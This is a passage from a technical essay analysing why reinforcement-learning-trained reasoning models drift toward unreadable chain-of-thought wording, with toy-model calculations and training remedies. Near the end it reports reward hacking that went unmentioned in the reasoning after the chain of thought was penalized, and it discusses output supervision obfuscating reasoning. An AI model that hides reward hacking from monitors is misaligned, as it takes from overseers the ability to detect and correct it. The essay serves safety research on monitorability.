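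Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift can come entirely from the answers. They argue that this still counts as language drift, because a model that follows human reasoning to an answer that people wouldn't reach must be interpreting the reasoning differently. That could be a problem for monitoring. But the theorem doesn't show that nonsense phrases raise reward, or that a readable model can't be just as accurate. Sullivan and Koller also note that it doesn't establish how much drift a given gain in reward requires in practice. DeepSeek's language-consistency reward slightly reduced performance. That result is more relevant to readability, but the reward measured only language mixing.

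### How small an effect could anyone detect?

To compare two success rates near 50%, a study that uses the usual 5% significance level and has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference δ needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.25 / δ² ≈ 3.9/δ²

rollouts of each style. Halving the difference quadruples the number.

| True difference in success rate | Rollouts needed of each style |
| --- | --- |
| 10 points | 390 |
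| 5 points | 1,600 |
| 1 point | 39,000 |
| 0.1 points | 3.9 million |
| 0.01 points | 390 million |

Mistakes by the judge make a difference harder to detect. If the two groups are equally large and one in five rollouts in each has the wrong label, a true difference of 1 point looks like 0.6 points, and the study needs about 109,000 rollouts of each style instead of 39,000.

A training run can respond to much smaller differences than a typical study can detect because it uses so many rollouts. R1-Zero's run had 10,400 updates of 512 rollouts each, or about 5.3 million rollouts in total. If half of them had been unreadable, and the model had solved about half of its problems throughout, the smallest detectable difference across the full set would have been 0.12 percentage points. If only 1% had been unreadable, it would have been about 0.6 points.

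The toy model gives a closer connection between detecting an effect and selecting for it. Over T updates, during which the unreadable share x stays roughly constant, the total push from selection divided by the typical size of the random movement is

(δ/σ) · √(T · n · x(1 − x)).

This is also the formula for the test statistic for comparing the success rates of all the readable and unreadable rollouts in the run. The step size η cancels out. So in the toy model, selection outweighs chance over a run to the extent that the difference in success would be detectable in the run's own records. In a run like R1-Zero's, selection and chance would be equal if the difference were about 0.2 percentage points for a style in 1% of rollouts, or about 0.04 percentage points for a style in half of them.

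These figures are higher than the limit of 0.01 points given earlier because that limit applies to a run that continues indefinitely. They would be higher still if they included groups whose attempts all succeed or all fail, and the noise from the choice of prompts. The ratio only compares selection with chance, and if η is very small, neither will change the style much before the run ends.

A developer could therefore learn a lot from rollouts it has already generated, as long as it compares attempts at the same problem. Suppose a model solves 90% of easy problems and writes unreadably in 1% of its attempts at them, and solves 10% of hard problems and writes unreadably in 9% of those attempts. Readability makes no difference to success on either kind. If the developer pools equal numbers of attempts at both, unreadable reasoning will look harmful, because the unreadable attempts succeed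 18% of the time and the readable ones 52%. Since Jose found that reasoning was less legible on harder questions, any pooled comparison is likely to be biased in this way. GRPO avoids this bias by comparing rollouts within a group, where every rollout attempts the same problem.

To check whether the disadvantage shrinks during training, the developer would have to divide the run into stages, which leaves fewer rollouts in each. With ten equal stages and half of the rollouts unreadable, the developer could use R1-Zero's records to reliably detect a difference of about 0.4 points within each stage.

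## Does random drift explain the rise better than other causes?

Random drift is probably not the main cause of the rise in strange wording, although chance may well determine which strange words a model adopts. An unbiased random walk gives a rare style no consistent upward push and, judging from the rough estimates of η, drift seems too slow to make such a style dominant within an ordinary run. A bias in what models write could provide a consistent push. Alternatively, odd wording may spread because it appears alongside good reasoning, helps the model solve problems, or reinforces itself as it becomes more common.

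### Drift with a biased supply of odd wording

A sentence has far more odd variants than sensible ones. If reward barely distinguishes between them, small accidental changes should tend to make the text odder. This would explain why models become strange in different ways and why many of the odd words have no apparent use. But nobody has measured whether accidental changes in language models do tend to make their text odder.

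Repeated runs can diverge by luck. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained the small model Qwen3.5-2B sixty times with GRPO, using the same 2,400 prompts in the same order. After each answer, the model rated itself from 0 to 9, and this rating was the reward. Half of the runs used one version of the rating question and half used another, but within each half only the random seed differed. The runs still produced very different models, including some that claimed human-like feelings and others that sounded like party loyalists or wrote "hyphenated word salad".

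Drift alone probably didn't cause the rise. Each update used 64 rollouts, and the runs lasted 600 updates, so in the toy model η would have to be at least 0.33 for a rare style to take over by chance. Feedback is a more likely explanation, because the reward came from the model being trained. If the model happened to start writing in a certain style, it could also start rating that style highly. RLVR has no such loop, since a separate program checks the answer.

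### Hitchhiking on good reasoning

A useless phrase can get a consistent push if it tends to occur alongside good reasoning. Some LessWrong contributors call the result vestigial reasoning.

Suppose a model uses methods A and B equally often. A succeeds 60% of the time and B 40%. An odd phrase appears in 3% of attempts with A and 1% of attempts with B, and never affects the outcome. The phrase will appear in 2.2% of successes and 1.8% of failures, so GRPO will strengthen it as though it were slightly useful.

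The push stops once the model uses only method A. If the phrase depends entirely on the method, its frequency will have risen only from 2% to 3%. A larger rise requires either a series of such events or a network that carries the phrase over to other methods.

Hitchhiking is more likely on hard problems. With a 1% pass rate and 256 rollouts per update, only about three rollouts succeed, so a quirk in one of them appears in about a third of the successful text. If the successful method is new and spreads quickly, the quirk may spread with it. In animals, sexual reproduction breaks up such accidental pairings by shuffling genes. Sampling can similarly separate a quirk from a method, because a language model chooses its words afresh in every rollout. The quirk will therefore fade unless the model has learned to associate it with the method.

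Hitchhiking doesn't inherently favour odd phrases over plain ones, so something else must explain why odd phrases become more common. Longer attempts may succeed more often because they leave time to try another approach, and they may also contain more stumbles. A phrase that spreads this way could later become useful as a cue. If the model has learned to begin a certain calculation after writing "illusions", deleting the word may prevent the calculation, even though another word could have worked just as well.

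### Useful or compressed wording

Reinforcement learning can produce new language when the language affects the reward. Sullivan and Koller cite a 2018 experiment by Mordatch and Abbeel, in which simple agents had to communicate to reach their goals and invented codes from abstract symbols. In a 2020 experiment by Lazaridou and colleagues, word meanings shifted as language models trained on games in which one model had to tell another which object it meant. A chain of thought also carries information from earlier to later parts of an attempt, so training could reshape it in the same way.

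Compression is the most popular version of this idea. Long reasoning is slow and expensive, and some developers penalize length, which would favour wording that conveys more in fewer tokens. Zhu and colleagues showed in 2026 that models can shorten text until people can't read it while other models still mostly understand it. They did this through prompting, so the models needed no special training.

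One small, informal experiment found evidence against compression. It compared how evenly models use their vocabulary. Text that packs more information into each token should use the vocabulary more evenly, and so have higher entropy. But the reasoning of a Qwen3-4B model trained with reinforcement learning had about 0.7 bits less entropy per token than that of a version trained only to follow instructions, which is roughly equivalent to choosing from a vocabulary 40% smaller. Reasoning from Qwen3-8B also had lower entropy than the model's ordinary answers.

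This is weak evidence because answers for users vary their wording for style, which reasoning can skip, and because the calculation ignored word order. Entropy might also fall at first, as the model drops stylistic variety, and rise later as it compresses the rest. Testing that would require a series of checkpoints, which the experimenter couldn't find. The Qwen models also weren't chosen for being hard to read, so their entropy results may not apply to o3.

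Compression explains clipped phrases such as "owner-gated" better than it explains loops. Repeating a word forty times uses tokens without adding information, and R1-Zero's responses became much longer during training. Odd words could be useful without being short, as "watchers" may be in o3's reasoning about who is grading it. But English already has words for most of the distinctions a model needs, so a private vocabulary would have to help in some other way.

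### Self-reinforcement as rewards rise

In the LessWrong post on the cause of strange words, jr suggests that a model's average reward rises during training, so every strange word in a successful attempt gets a stronger reward than before. jr calls this speculative and asks readers to find flaws in it.

Under GRPO, the reward for each success in fact gets weaker, because the algorithm subtracts the group average.

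| Pass rate | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure | Average advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | +3 | −0.33 | 0 |
| 50% | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| 90% | +0.33 | −3 | 0 |

A style that makes no difference to success gets an average push of zero at every pass rate. jr's post refers to PPO, which subtracts a critic's prediction from the reward, but the result doesn't depend on the subtraction. With raw rewards, each success in readable text would make unreadable text less likely, and on average these pushes would cancel out those from successes in unreadable text. Without the subtraction, the noise would grow with the pass rate, so rising rewards could speed up drift but wouldn't give it a direction.

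A style can reinforce itself if it is part of a successful method, as in the "rich-get-richer" dynamics of Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*. But that feedback favours whichever style is already common, and at the start of training that is normally readable text.

jr's other suggestion, that strange words encourage one another as they become denser, is more promising. A model reads its own earlier text, so one odd word can make the next more likely. If each odd word leads on average to m more, a single one produces 1/(1 − m) in total, which is 2 when m is 0.5 and 10 when m is 0.9. A modest change in the habit can therefore cause a large rise in the count.

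This effect also means that random changes in m can raise the average number of odd words even when m is equally likely to rise or fall. If m starts at 0.8, which gives 5 odd words, and is equally likely to move to 0.7 or 0.9, the total becomes either 3.3 or 10, for an average of 6.7. Density could turn the change into loops regardless of what starts it.

### Language drift on novel tasks

Sullivan and Koller propose that language drift is a side effect of learning new behaviour. They begin with RL's Razor, a finding by Shenfeld and colleagues that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model. If the model can already do a task, training only has to draw out existing behaviour, so the language should barely change. On a novel task, training has to find new behaviour, and with no reward for readable reasoning, that behaviour may include new language.

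They checked this with the legibility test described earlier. Their three small models had learned only to continue text before training on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. The scores below combine results from every point at which they cut off the reasoning. A negative score means the RLVR reasoning was less legible than reasoning from models trained on worked examples, at checkpoints matched as closely as possible for accuracy.

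| Model | Accuracy before training | After RLVR | After worked examples | Legibility to other models | Legibility to runs trained the same way |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.28 | −0.15 |
| Gemma | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.18 | −0.14 |
| Qwen | 61% | 79% | 63% | +0.01 | +0.39 |

(The starting accuracy includes attempts in which the model answered correctly but then carried on writing new questions.)

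The pattern fits the hypothesis, since only Qwen could already solve most of the problems and only Qwen's reasoning stayed as legible as before. But Llama and Gemma also had very low pass rates, and in the toy model, selection against nonsense is weaker when pass rates are low, if nonsense ruins a fixed fraction of successes. The pattern also fits usefulness, because a new method may need new wording, and hitchhiking, because a few early successes would have had a large influence.

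To separate the effect of a low pass rate from that of novelty, researchers could choose two sets of problems that the same model solves 2% of the time. One set would require an unfamiliar method, and the other a familiar calculation so long that the model usually makes a mistake. Legibility should fall on both sets if weak selection is the cause, but mainly on the first if novelty is.

Training on worked examples may have made the models more legible, because those examples contain clear human-written reasoning. Without a legibility score for the base models, we can't tell how much of the gap between these models and the RLVR-trained ones came from RLVR making reasoning less legible. In the clearest published example of drift, a Llama model confused the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it, which looks more like a mistake than a new language.

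Sullivan and Koller also argue that each RLVR run drifted in its own direction, because Llama and Gemma runs understood one another less well than runs trained on worked examples did. This would be important evidence for chance, but confusing text would also be hard for other runs to read. A better test would measure whether each model can continue its own reasoning much more accurately than its sibling models can continue it. If it can, it has probably developed private habits, but if it does as badly as they do, the text is probably just poor.

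Giving a Llama RLVR model a different chain of thought lowered the probability of its original answer by about 0.6 to 0.7 on average. The reasoning as a whole therefore affected the answer, but this doesn't show that the odd parts of it did.

### Does higher reward require stranger language?

From their theorem that any limit on language drift also limits reward, Sullivan and Koller conclude that developers may be unable to make reasoning easier to monitor without harming performance. The proof depends on how they define drift. They take the average over prompts x of

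Σ P(z, y | x) · ln[P(z, y | x) / π(z, y | x)],

where z is the reasoning, y is the answer, P is the distribution of human writing and π is the model's distribution. This KL divergence becomes very large when a model almost never writes something that people sometimes write. It is much less sensitive to a model writing things that people never would.

Suppose people use "so" and "therefore" equally often at some point in a solution, and a model writes "so" 99.99% of the time. Its drift is about 3.9, although every sentence is plain English. A model that writes exactly like a person in half of its attempts and writes gibberish in the rest has a drift of only about 0.7. Unlimited drift, which the paper proves RLVR permits, therefore doesn't have to involve unreadable text, because a model that settled completely on one plain style would also reach it.

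The theorem about reward has a similar weakness. A model with the highest possible reward never gives a wrong answer, but people sometimes do, so by this definition the model's drift is infinite. Any model whose drift stays within a finite limit must therefore earn less than the highest possible reward. Mixing in a little of the best model's behaviour would raise its reward but push its drift past the limit.

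The theorem therefore holds even if a readable model with human reasoning and perfect answers earns equal reward. But if we measure drift only in the reasoning, this model has no drift, so limiting drift does not lower the highest achievable reward.

Sullivan and Koller reply that such a model must have changed what the reasoning means, at least on tasks that people usually get wrong. But a model could instead write correct reasoning that people can follow, even if they rarely think of it. Suppose someone collected human solutions to a hard problem and kept only those that reach the right answer. A model that wrote only these solutions would earn the maximum reward using reasoning that a person could have written.

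If we reverse the KL divergence so that it averages over what the model writes, such a model's distance from human writing is −ln p, where p is the share of human solutions that are correct. This distance is 0.5 if people succeed 60% of the time, 4.6 if they succeed 1% of the time, and 13.8 if they succeed once in a million attempts. A limit on the distance that is looser than −ln p still allows the maximum reward, but a tighter one reduces it. The usual KL penalty also averages over the model's text, but it measures distance from an earlier model instead of from human writing.

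This calculation shows only that a readable solution can exist, not that training will find it. Keeping text readable may still reduce performance in practice, as DeepSeek's language-consistency reward did. Sullivan and Koller haven't yet tested this theorem experimentally.

### Separating selection from luck

Trait Selection Decomposition, a recent framework from Apollo Research and collaborators, aims to make arguments about training pressures quantitative. The researchers verified it empirically across training pipelines and models. They are mainly concerned with misaligned behaviour, but the framework could also apply to odd wording, since that is a trait too.

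Any measurement of this kind has to separate selection from luck. The Price equation, a general result in evolutionary genetics, helps show why that is difficult. It relates the change in a trait's frequency to the covariance between the trait and reproductive success. Because ordinary GRPO acts on log-odds, the corresponding equation in the toy model (not to be confused with Apollo Research's own framework) is

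change in log-odds = η × covariance(advantage, odd wording) + change unrelated to reward.

The covariance is positive if odd rollouts have higher advantages than plain ones. The last term includes the effects of a KL penalty, an entropy bonus and any bias in the supply of new wording.

The covariance measured in a single batch reflects both selection and luck. Suppose that 10% of 512 rollouts contain odd wording, which lowers a 50% pass rate by 0.1 percentage points. The true covariance is −0.00018, but chance typically moves the measured value by 0.013, about seventy times as much. The measured value correctly accounts for the update's effect on the model, whether the cause was selection or luck. But it can't all be attributed to selection, because random rewards would also produce a nonzero covariance in most batches.

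Repeating one update many times would separate the parts:

1. Start from a saved checkpoint, sample a new batch, apply one update to a copy of the model, and measure the change in odd wording. Repeat this with many new batches.
2. Do the same again, but shuffle the advantages at random within each group before every update.
3. Compare the two sets of results. The average change with shuffled advantages is unrelated to which rollouts succeeded. The difference between the two averages comes from selection, and the spread within the unshuffled set shows the noise in a single update.

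One update changes the wording very little, so the researchers would have to compare the probabilities the model gives to fixed passages instead of counting words in new samples. They would also need to repeat this at several checkpoints, since selection may weaken or reverse during a run.

The difference between the averages would still reflect both usefulness and hitchhiking, because both make odd wording more common among successes. Sampling many continuations of the same partial reasoning could distinguish them. Continuations that begin with odd wording should succeed more often than the others if the wording is useful, but not if it only hitchhikes on a good method, because they all share the same earlier reasoning.

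### Comparing repeated runs

Training the same model with many seeds is a more direct test. Drift is usually expected to take runs in different directions and selection to take them in the same one, but both have exceptions. If the new wordings a model samples are biased toward strange ones, every run can become stranger without selection. Selection can also produce different words in different runs if several work equally well.

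| Explanation | Total odd wording | Particular words | With more rollouts per update, at the same η | Success when the next words are odd |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unbiased drift | No consistent direction in log-odds | Differ between seeds | Seeds differ less | Same or slightly lower |
| Drift with a biased supply | Rises in most seeds | Differ between seeds | Rises less if the wording is slightly harmful | Same or slightly lower |
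| Hitchhiking | Rises when a successful method spreads | Often differ | Accidental associations matter less, consistent ones remain | Same |
| Useful wording | Rises in most seeds | Repeat, unless several work equally well | Rises at least as reliably | Higher |
| Self-reinforcement | Rises faster as it becomes denser | Depend on what started it | Depends on what started it | Same |

The batch-size prediction is the most specific to drift. In the toy model, if a neutral style has frequency x, its log-odds typically change by η√(T·x(1 − x)/n) over T updates with n rollouts each. Quadrupling the rollouts per update should therefore halve the spread between seeds. If selection causes the change, the average change across seeds should stay about the same.

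This experiment would take a lot of compute. With η = 0.1, 128 rollouts per update and a neutral style at 10%, the log-odds typically change by only about 0.08 over 1,000 updates, which moves the frequency by about 0.8 percentage points. Measuring each run's final frequency to within 0.2 points would take about 22,500 rollouts. Detecting a halved spread with 80% probability would take about 20 seeds at each batch size, while five seeds at each size would give only about a 20% chance.

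Training on more varied tasks could help identify useful wording. In *Physics of RL*, more diverse training lets a generally useful pattern take over even if it starts out very rare. An odd word that helps on many kinds of task should therefore spread more easily when training covers more of them. The odd words o3 used most varied by type of task, which fits habits specific to certain tasks somewhat better than a vocabulary that is useful everywhere.

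### A test from the study of language change

People who study the history of languages face the same problem when one form of a word replaces another, as "snuck" has partly replaced "sneaked". Some have borrowed the frequency increment test from genetics. For each pair of successive measurements, they rescale the change in frequency:

Y = (x₂ − x₁) / √(x₁(1 − x₁)(t₂ − t₁)).

Here x₁ and x₂ are the frequencies at times t₁ and t₂. Under Wright–Fisher drift, the values of Y should average about zero and have the same spread at every frequency. If their average clearly differs from zero, the test rejects drift.

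For a language model, x could be the share of rollouts that contain a certain odd word. Suppose it is 1.0%, 1.4%, 1.9%, 2.2%, 3.0% and 3.3% at six evenly spaced checkpoints. The five values of Y average 0.035 with a standard deviation of 0.015, which gives p = 0.007. The rise looks too steady for unbiased drift. But if the researcher keeps only the first, fourth and last checkpoints, p rises to about 0.09, so the result can depend on which checkpoints are used.

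More seriously, the test can't distinguish selection from a biased supply or from hitchhiking, since all three would cause a steady rise. A significant result would therefore rule out only the weakest version of the drift hypothesis.

If a researcher tests 1,000 neutral words, about ten will have p below 0.01 by chance, and choosing words that had already become common would produce even more false positives. Sampling error also makes rises look less steady, which can hide real selection. With 1,000 rollouts per checkpoint, a frequency of 1% has a standard error of 0.3 percentage points, about as large as some of the changes in the example.

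The formula for Y also assumes that drift acts on frequencies, whereas ordinary GRPO acts on log-odds, so the researcher would have to estimate how the noise varies with frequency, ideally by repeating updates from a saved checkpoint. A change in the training data or the maximum response length could change the frequencies of many words at once, as may have happened when DeepSeek doubled R1-Zero's length limit.

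### Does a similar rise at several companies count against drift?

If five independent runs all became stranger, unbiased drift would be an unlikely explanation. If log-odds were equally likely to rise or fall, they would rise in all five runs only one time in 32. But a biased supply would also make them rise in all five, so we can't tell it apart from selection by the shared direction alone.

The starting point also gives the changes a direction, because a model trained on human text begins close to human language and most possible changes take it further away. If its wording depends on thousands of separate habits and each one changes at random, the total distance from the starting style will grow in practically every run. The text needn't become unreadable, since many of the changes could be as harmless as a preference for "so" over "therefore". Drift explains an increase in unreadable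 text less easily than an increase in distance.

The companies' models aren't independent either. They learn from overlapping collections of web text, and some learn from text that other models wrote. People are also more likely to publish examples of strange reasoning than ordinary reasoning. Claude's readable reasoning is a partial exception to the pattern, but Anthropic trained on the reasoning itself, so it is a poor test of what outcome rewards do.

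Finding the same words in different models would be much stronger evidence for selection, as long as the models hadn't learned them from one another. But the reported cases mostly differ. R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese, Meta's model produced runs of very improbable tokens, and o3 overused certain English words. "Illusions" appears in reasoning from both o3 and GPT-5, but OpenAI made both models, so the later one could have inherited the word.

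## Which training settings would counteract it, and at what cost?

A small penalty for unreadable text would probably be the easiest way to counteract drift, but grading a model's reasoning can teach it to stop writing down things people want to know. A weak KL penalty for moving away from a fixed, readable version of the model avoids that risk and should limit drift, though it may slow learning. Larger batches and smaller steps help only if unreadable reasoning lowers reward.

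In the toy model, chance matters most when N_e|s| = nδ/(ησ) is about one or less. A developer can change the quantities in this formula or add a force it leaves out.

| Setting | Effect in the toy model | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More rollouts per update | Raises n | More computing |
| Smaller steps | Lowers η | More updates |
| Shorter or easier tasks | Often strengthens selection | Less practice on hard problems |
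| Penalty for unreadable text | Adds to δ | A judge, and the risk that the model games it |
| KL penalty | Pulls the style back towards its starting frequency | Slower learning |
| Fine-tuning on readable examples | Resets the style from time to time | Possible loss of new skills |

### Larger batches and smaller steps

Doubling the batch size n or halving the learning rate η doubles N_e|s|. Either change requires about twice as many rollouts in total, because doubling n doubles the rollouts per update, and halving η doubles the number of updates needed to teach the model as much. Training finishes sooner with the larger batch because many machines can generate the rollouts in parallel. But developers who raise the learning rate along with the batch size lose some or all of the increase in N_e|s|.

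Less noise makes selection more reliable, whether it favors or opposes an unreadable style. The table shows the probability that such a style eventually takes over if training continues indefinitely. It assumes that the style starts in 1% of rollouts and raises or lowers a 50% success rate by 0.1 percentage points, with η = 0.1.

| Rollouts per update | If it lowers success | If it raises success |
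| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 0.9% | 1.2% |
| 512 | 0.00000003% | 19% |
| 4,096 | Practically zero | 81% |

A developer who doesn't know the sign of δ therefore can't tell whether a larger batch will protect readable reasoning or help replace it.

Shorter tasks and credit for individual turns should also strengthen selection, according to the earlier calculations. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that RLVR tends to make reasoning more monitorable, but that very hard tasks produce negligible gains compared with tasks of medium difficulty. Training with a longer context may also reduce the gains, even when it improves performance. Monitorability isn't the same as readability, but the result for hard tasks is what we would expect if rare rewards weaken selection. However, developers use long, hard tasks to teach models to do such tasks, so avoiding them would limit what models learn.

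### Why a small penalty can be enough

Suppose that the reward for a correct answer is 1 and that the developer subtracts λ from the reward of every unreadable rollout. The gap in average reward between readable and unreadable rollouts grows from δ to δ + λ, so

N_e|s| = n(δ + λ)/(ησ),

as long as λ is small enough to leave σ almost unchanged. A penalty of 0.01 is worth one percentage point of success. That is little compared with the reward for solving the problem, but it is ten times the 0.1-point disadvantage in the earlier examples. With 512 rollouts per update, it has these effects:

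| Effect of unreadable text on success | N_e\|s\| without the penalty | N_e\|s\| with the penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lowers it by 0.1 points | 10, against | 113, against |
| None | 0 | 102, against |
| Raises it by 0.5 points | 51, in favour | 51, against |
| Raises it by 2 points | 205, in favour | 102, in favour |

When the task reward barely depends on style, as the drift hypothesis assumes, the penalty on unreadable text determines whether it spreads. If unreadable text helps the model earn task reward, the penalty has to exceed that benefit to stop it from spreading.

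The judge doesn't have to be very accurate. If it flags 60% of unreadable rollouts and 10% of readable ones, the average penalty is 0.6λ for unreadable rollouts and 0.1λ for readable ones, a difference of half of λ. In the table's second row, N_e|s| would fall from 102 to 51, which is still ample for selection to outweigh drift. But a judge with this average accuracy can still miss one unreadable style entirely. That style would get no penalty, and it may replace the styles that the judge does flag.

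GRPO's division by the standard deviation can make a small penalty much stronger than the developer intended. Suppose that all eight rollouts in a group solve the problem and one of them is unreadable. Without a penalty, the group would have no effect on the model. With a penalty of 0.01, seven rollouts earn 1 and one earns 0.99. After the division, the unreadable rollout has an advantage of −2.65, and it would have the same advantage if the penalty were 0.001 or 0.1. The same happens when all eight rollouts fail. If most groups in a run either all succeed or all fail, the penalty could therefore account for much of the update. Dr. GRPO avoids this by leaving out the division, which gives the unreadable rollout an advantage of about −0.009.

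### What language rewards have cost

The closest thing to a readability reward in published training runs is a reward for keeping to one language. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that adding this reward to a 7-billion-parameter model left mathematics performance about the same and made coding performance slightly worse. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people prefer readable output. The loss could mean that mixing languages helped the model write code, or that the extra reward interfered with learning the task.

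*Magistral* (2025), a report on Mistral's reasoning model, describes a reward for keeping to one language that did not seem to reduce performance on reasoning tasks. In early experiments, the model's outputs often mixed English, Chinese and Russian. Mistral translated 10% of its English problems into six other languages and gave a bonus of 0.1 when the problem, the reasoning and the answer were all in the same language. Software removed code and mathematical notation, and then a simple text classifier identified the language. After this training, the model followed the user's language with very little switching and could even reason in languages outside the translated set.

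*Beyond English-Centric Training* (2025) found a clearer drop in performance when a German-trained model was given a consistency reward, which kept it to the required language up to 99.9% of the time. The paper suggests that switching languages lets a model use whichever language it reasons in best. If so, much of the drop comes from requiring a particular language, and a developer who only wants readable reasoning could let the model reason in English and translate the result.

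A stricter reward doesn't guarantee better text. *Think Natively* (2025) describes a reward of 0 when a language detector finds only the required language in both the reasoning and the answer, and −1 otherwise. It added a second reward from a stronger model, which judged how well the reasoning matched reasoning in another language. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) found that the resulting system, M-Thinker, still often used Chinese and English words in its reasoning. The model had apparently learned to add enough words in the target language to pass the detector, while relying on English and Chinese to earn the second reward. One sample mixes Thai with Chinese and English fragments such as "up to number less than 2010".

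None of these rewards would detect o3's odd English vocabulary. That would take a judge that checks whether the text makes sense, such as a language model with the legibility rubric of Emmons and colleagues. Running such a judge on every rollout is expensive, but a developer could grade only a random tenth of the groups. Without the division by the standard deviation, this cuts the average effect of a 0.01 penalty to 0.001. With 512 rollouts per update, N_e|s| is still about 10.

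### A KL penalty as a restoring force

A KL penalty works differently, because it pulls the style back towards its frequency in a reference model whatever moved it away. Rad and colleagues worked out the effect on the share of wrong answers. If we apply their equation to the share x of unreadable rollouts, the penalty contributes

dx/dt = −β · x(1 − x) · [L(x) − L(x_ref)],

where L(x) is the log-odds of x, x_ref is the share in the reference model, and β is the strength of the penalty. Dividing by x(1 − x) gives the change in log-odds, so each update closes a fraction β of the gap.

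Rad and colleagues prove that any positive β creates exactly one stable equilibrium between 0 and 1. If the reward carries no information about the trait, the equilibrium is the reference model's own level. For style, this means a neutral unreadable style stays about as common as in the reference model. A harmful style settles below that level, and a useful one settles above it but doesn't take over completely.

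Random noise still moves the frequency around the equilibrium. In the toy model, the log-odds of a neutral style typically stay within about η√(x(1 − x)/(2βn)) of their equilibrium value. For a style in 10% of rollouts, with η = 0.1, β = 0.001 and 128 rollouts per update, this distance is about 0.06, so the frequency usually stays between 9.5% and 10.5%. Without the penalty, the spread would keep growing, and a typical run might end near 5% or 20% after 100,000 updates.

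The penalty should also help if the cause is a biased supply of odd wording instead of unbiased drift. Suppose that accidental changes raise the log-odds of an unreadable style by 0.0005 per update, starting from 1% of rollouts. After 10,000 updates, the toy model gives:

| KL penalty | Unreadable rollouts |
| --- | --- |
| None | 60% |
| β = 0.001, with a new reference model every 400 updates | 38% |
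| β = 0.001, with a fixed reference model | 1.6% |

The second row follows DeepSeek's schedule for R1-Zero, which removes most of the protection. The reference model's reasoning also has to be readable from the start, because a KL penalty preserves strange habits as strongly as ordinary ones.

These figures may be optimistic for rare styles. With an ordinary gradient step, which adds a second factor of x(1 − x), the penalty would pull a style at 1% back about a hundred times more slowly. The equilibrium for a neutral style would not change. None of this has been tested experimentally, since Rad and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero in their training runs.

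The penalty also resists useful changes. If a penalty had closed 0.1% of the gap in the log-odds of a correct answer at each update, the perfect-checker run of Rad and colleagues would have reached an accuracy of only about 17% instead of 20.8%. Skills that the reward teaches quickly would suffer less, because the reward's push would easily outweigh the penalty's weak pull. The low algebra scores that d'Aliberti and colleagues found with their strongest penalty suggest that the loss of useful learning can be serious.

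### Resetting the style with readable examples

A developer could also let the wording drift for a while and then correct it by fine-tuning the model on readable reasoning. In the example with a biased supply, a complete reset every 2,000 updates would keep the unreadable share at or below about 2.7%.

Fine-tuning on examples imposes a style very effectively. In *Beyond English-Centric Training*, a model that learned from Chinese examples kept to one language 99.7% of the time. But it did worse on problems in other languages, apparently because it had learned thought patterns tied to Chinese. A reset that uses reasoning from people or an older model could similarly erase methods the newer model had discovered.

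To reduce this risk, the developer can build the examples from the model's own successful rollouts and discard the unreadable ones. Suppose 20% of the successes are unreadable, and a judge rejects 80% of those and 10% of the readable ones. About 5% of the remaining examples will be unreadable. The judge has to read only the rollouts that might become examples, which is much less work than reading every rollout. But if the model has found a method that it can express only in strange text, the filter will remove that method too.

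There is little direct evidence on how well resets work, and no published study seems to have measured readability before a reset, after it, and again once reinforcement learning resumed. The essay *open weight training practices and implications for cot* reviews how developers train open models and urges close attention to the practices that could affect their reasoning. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) tested a related method, supervised fine-tuning on reasoning that the model produced itself. It also tested reinforcement learning with rewards from a monitor, and a form of self-distillation in which the model learns from its current outputs. All three generally made the reasoning more useful to monitors, but the size of the improvement varied between models and monitors. On some tasks, the paper's two measures of monitorability led to different conclusions.

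### The objection to grading reasoning

Many safety researchers oppose any reward or penalty on the chain of thought, because a model can avoid a penalty for bad reasoning by hiding it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives a recent example of such a penalty, from a training run in which Google accidentally penalized the model for shortcuts in its written reasoning.

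Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), found that terms related to reward hacking (getting the reward by a shortcut that the developer didn't intend) became 61% less frequent in the model's output over the course of training. But features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model's reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks grew in line with those features, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common.

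Google compared this with a similar run in which the grader couldn't see the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant there, so the penalty probably caused the decline. The run was small and didn't contribute to any production model, and two runs can't show how large the effect would usually be.

This result is to be expected under the toy model. If two rollouts use the same cheat and only one mentions it, a penalty of λ on the mention gives the other rollout an advantage of λ. A penalty of 0.01 therefore selects against mentioning the cheat as strongly as a readability penalty of 0.01 selects for readable text.

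Accidental grading doesn't always do obvious damage. OpenAI also found that it had graded some models' reasoning by mistake, and concluded after investigating that this was unlikely to have substantially affected monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* says OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the added concern that the incident would otherwise have caused.

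Leaving the reasoning ungraded also carries some risk. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that a penalty on the final output alone can change the reasoning in two ways. A model that learns to write safe-looking outputs may generalize the habit to its reasoning. Safe-looking reasoning may also make a safe-looking output more likely, in which case training strengthens both. The paper introduces two mitigations that improved both monitorability and task performance compared with ordinary training.

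### Is a penalty on form safer?

A penalty on form alone should be less dangerous than the one in Google's run. A pure readability penalty would not lower the reward for a rollout containing the plain English sentence "I'll hard-code the expected outputs", so it would not directly train the model to hide the plan. Mistral's language bonus is close to this ideal, because a language classifier does not detect whether the reasoning describes cheating.

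A language model that judges readability is less neutral. Suppose it wrongly flags 5% of readable rollouts that mention a cheat and 3% of otherwise similar rollouts that don't. With λ = 0.01, mentioning the cheat lowers the reward by 0.0002 on average. That is a fiftieth of the penalty, but with 512 rollouts per update it gives an N_e|s| of about 2, enough for selection to matter over a long run. A developer could check for this bias before training by giving the judge pairs of passages that differ only in whether they mention a cheat.

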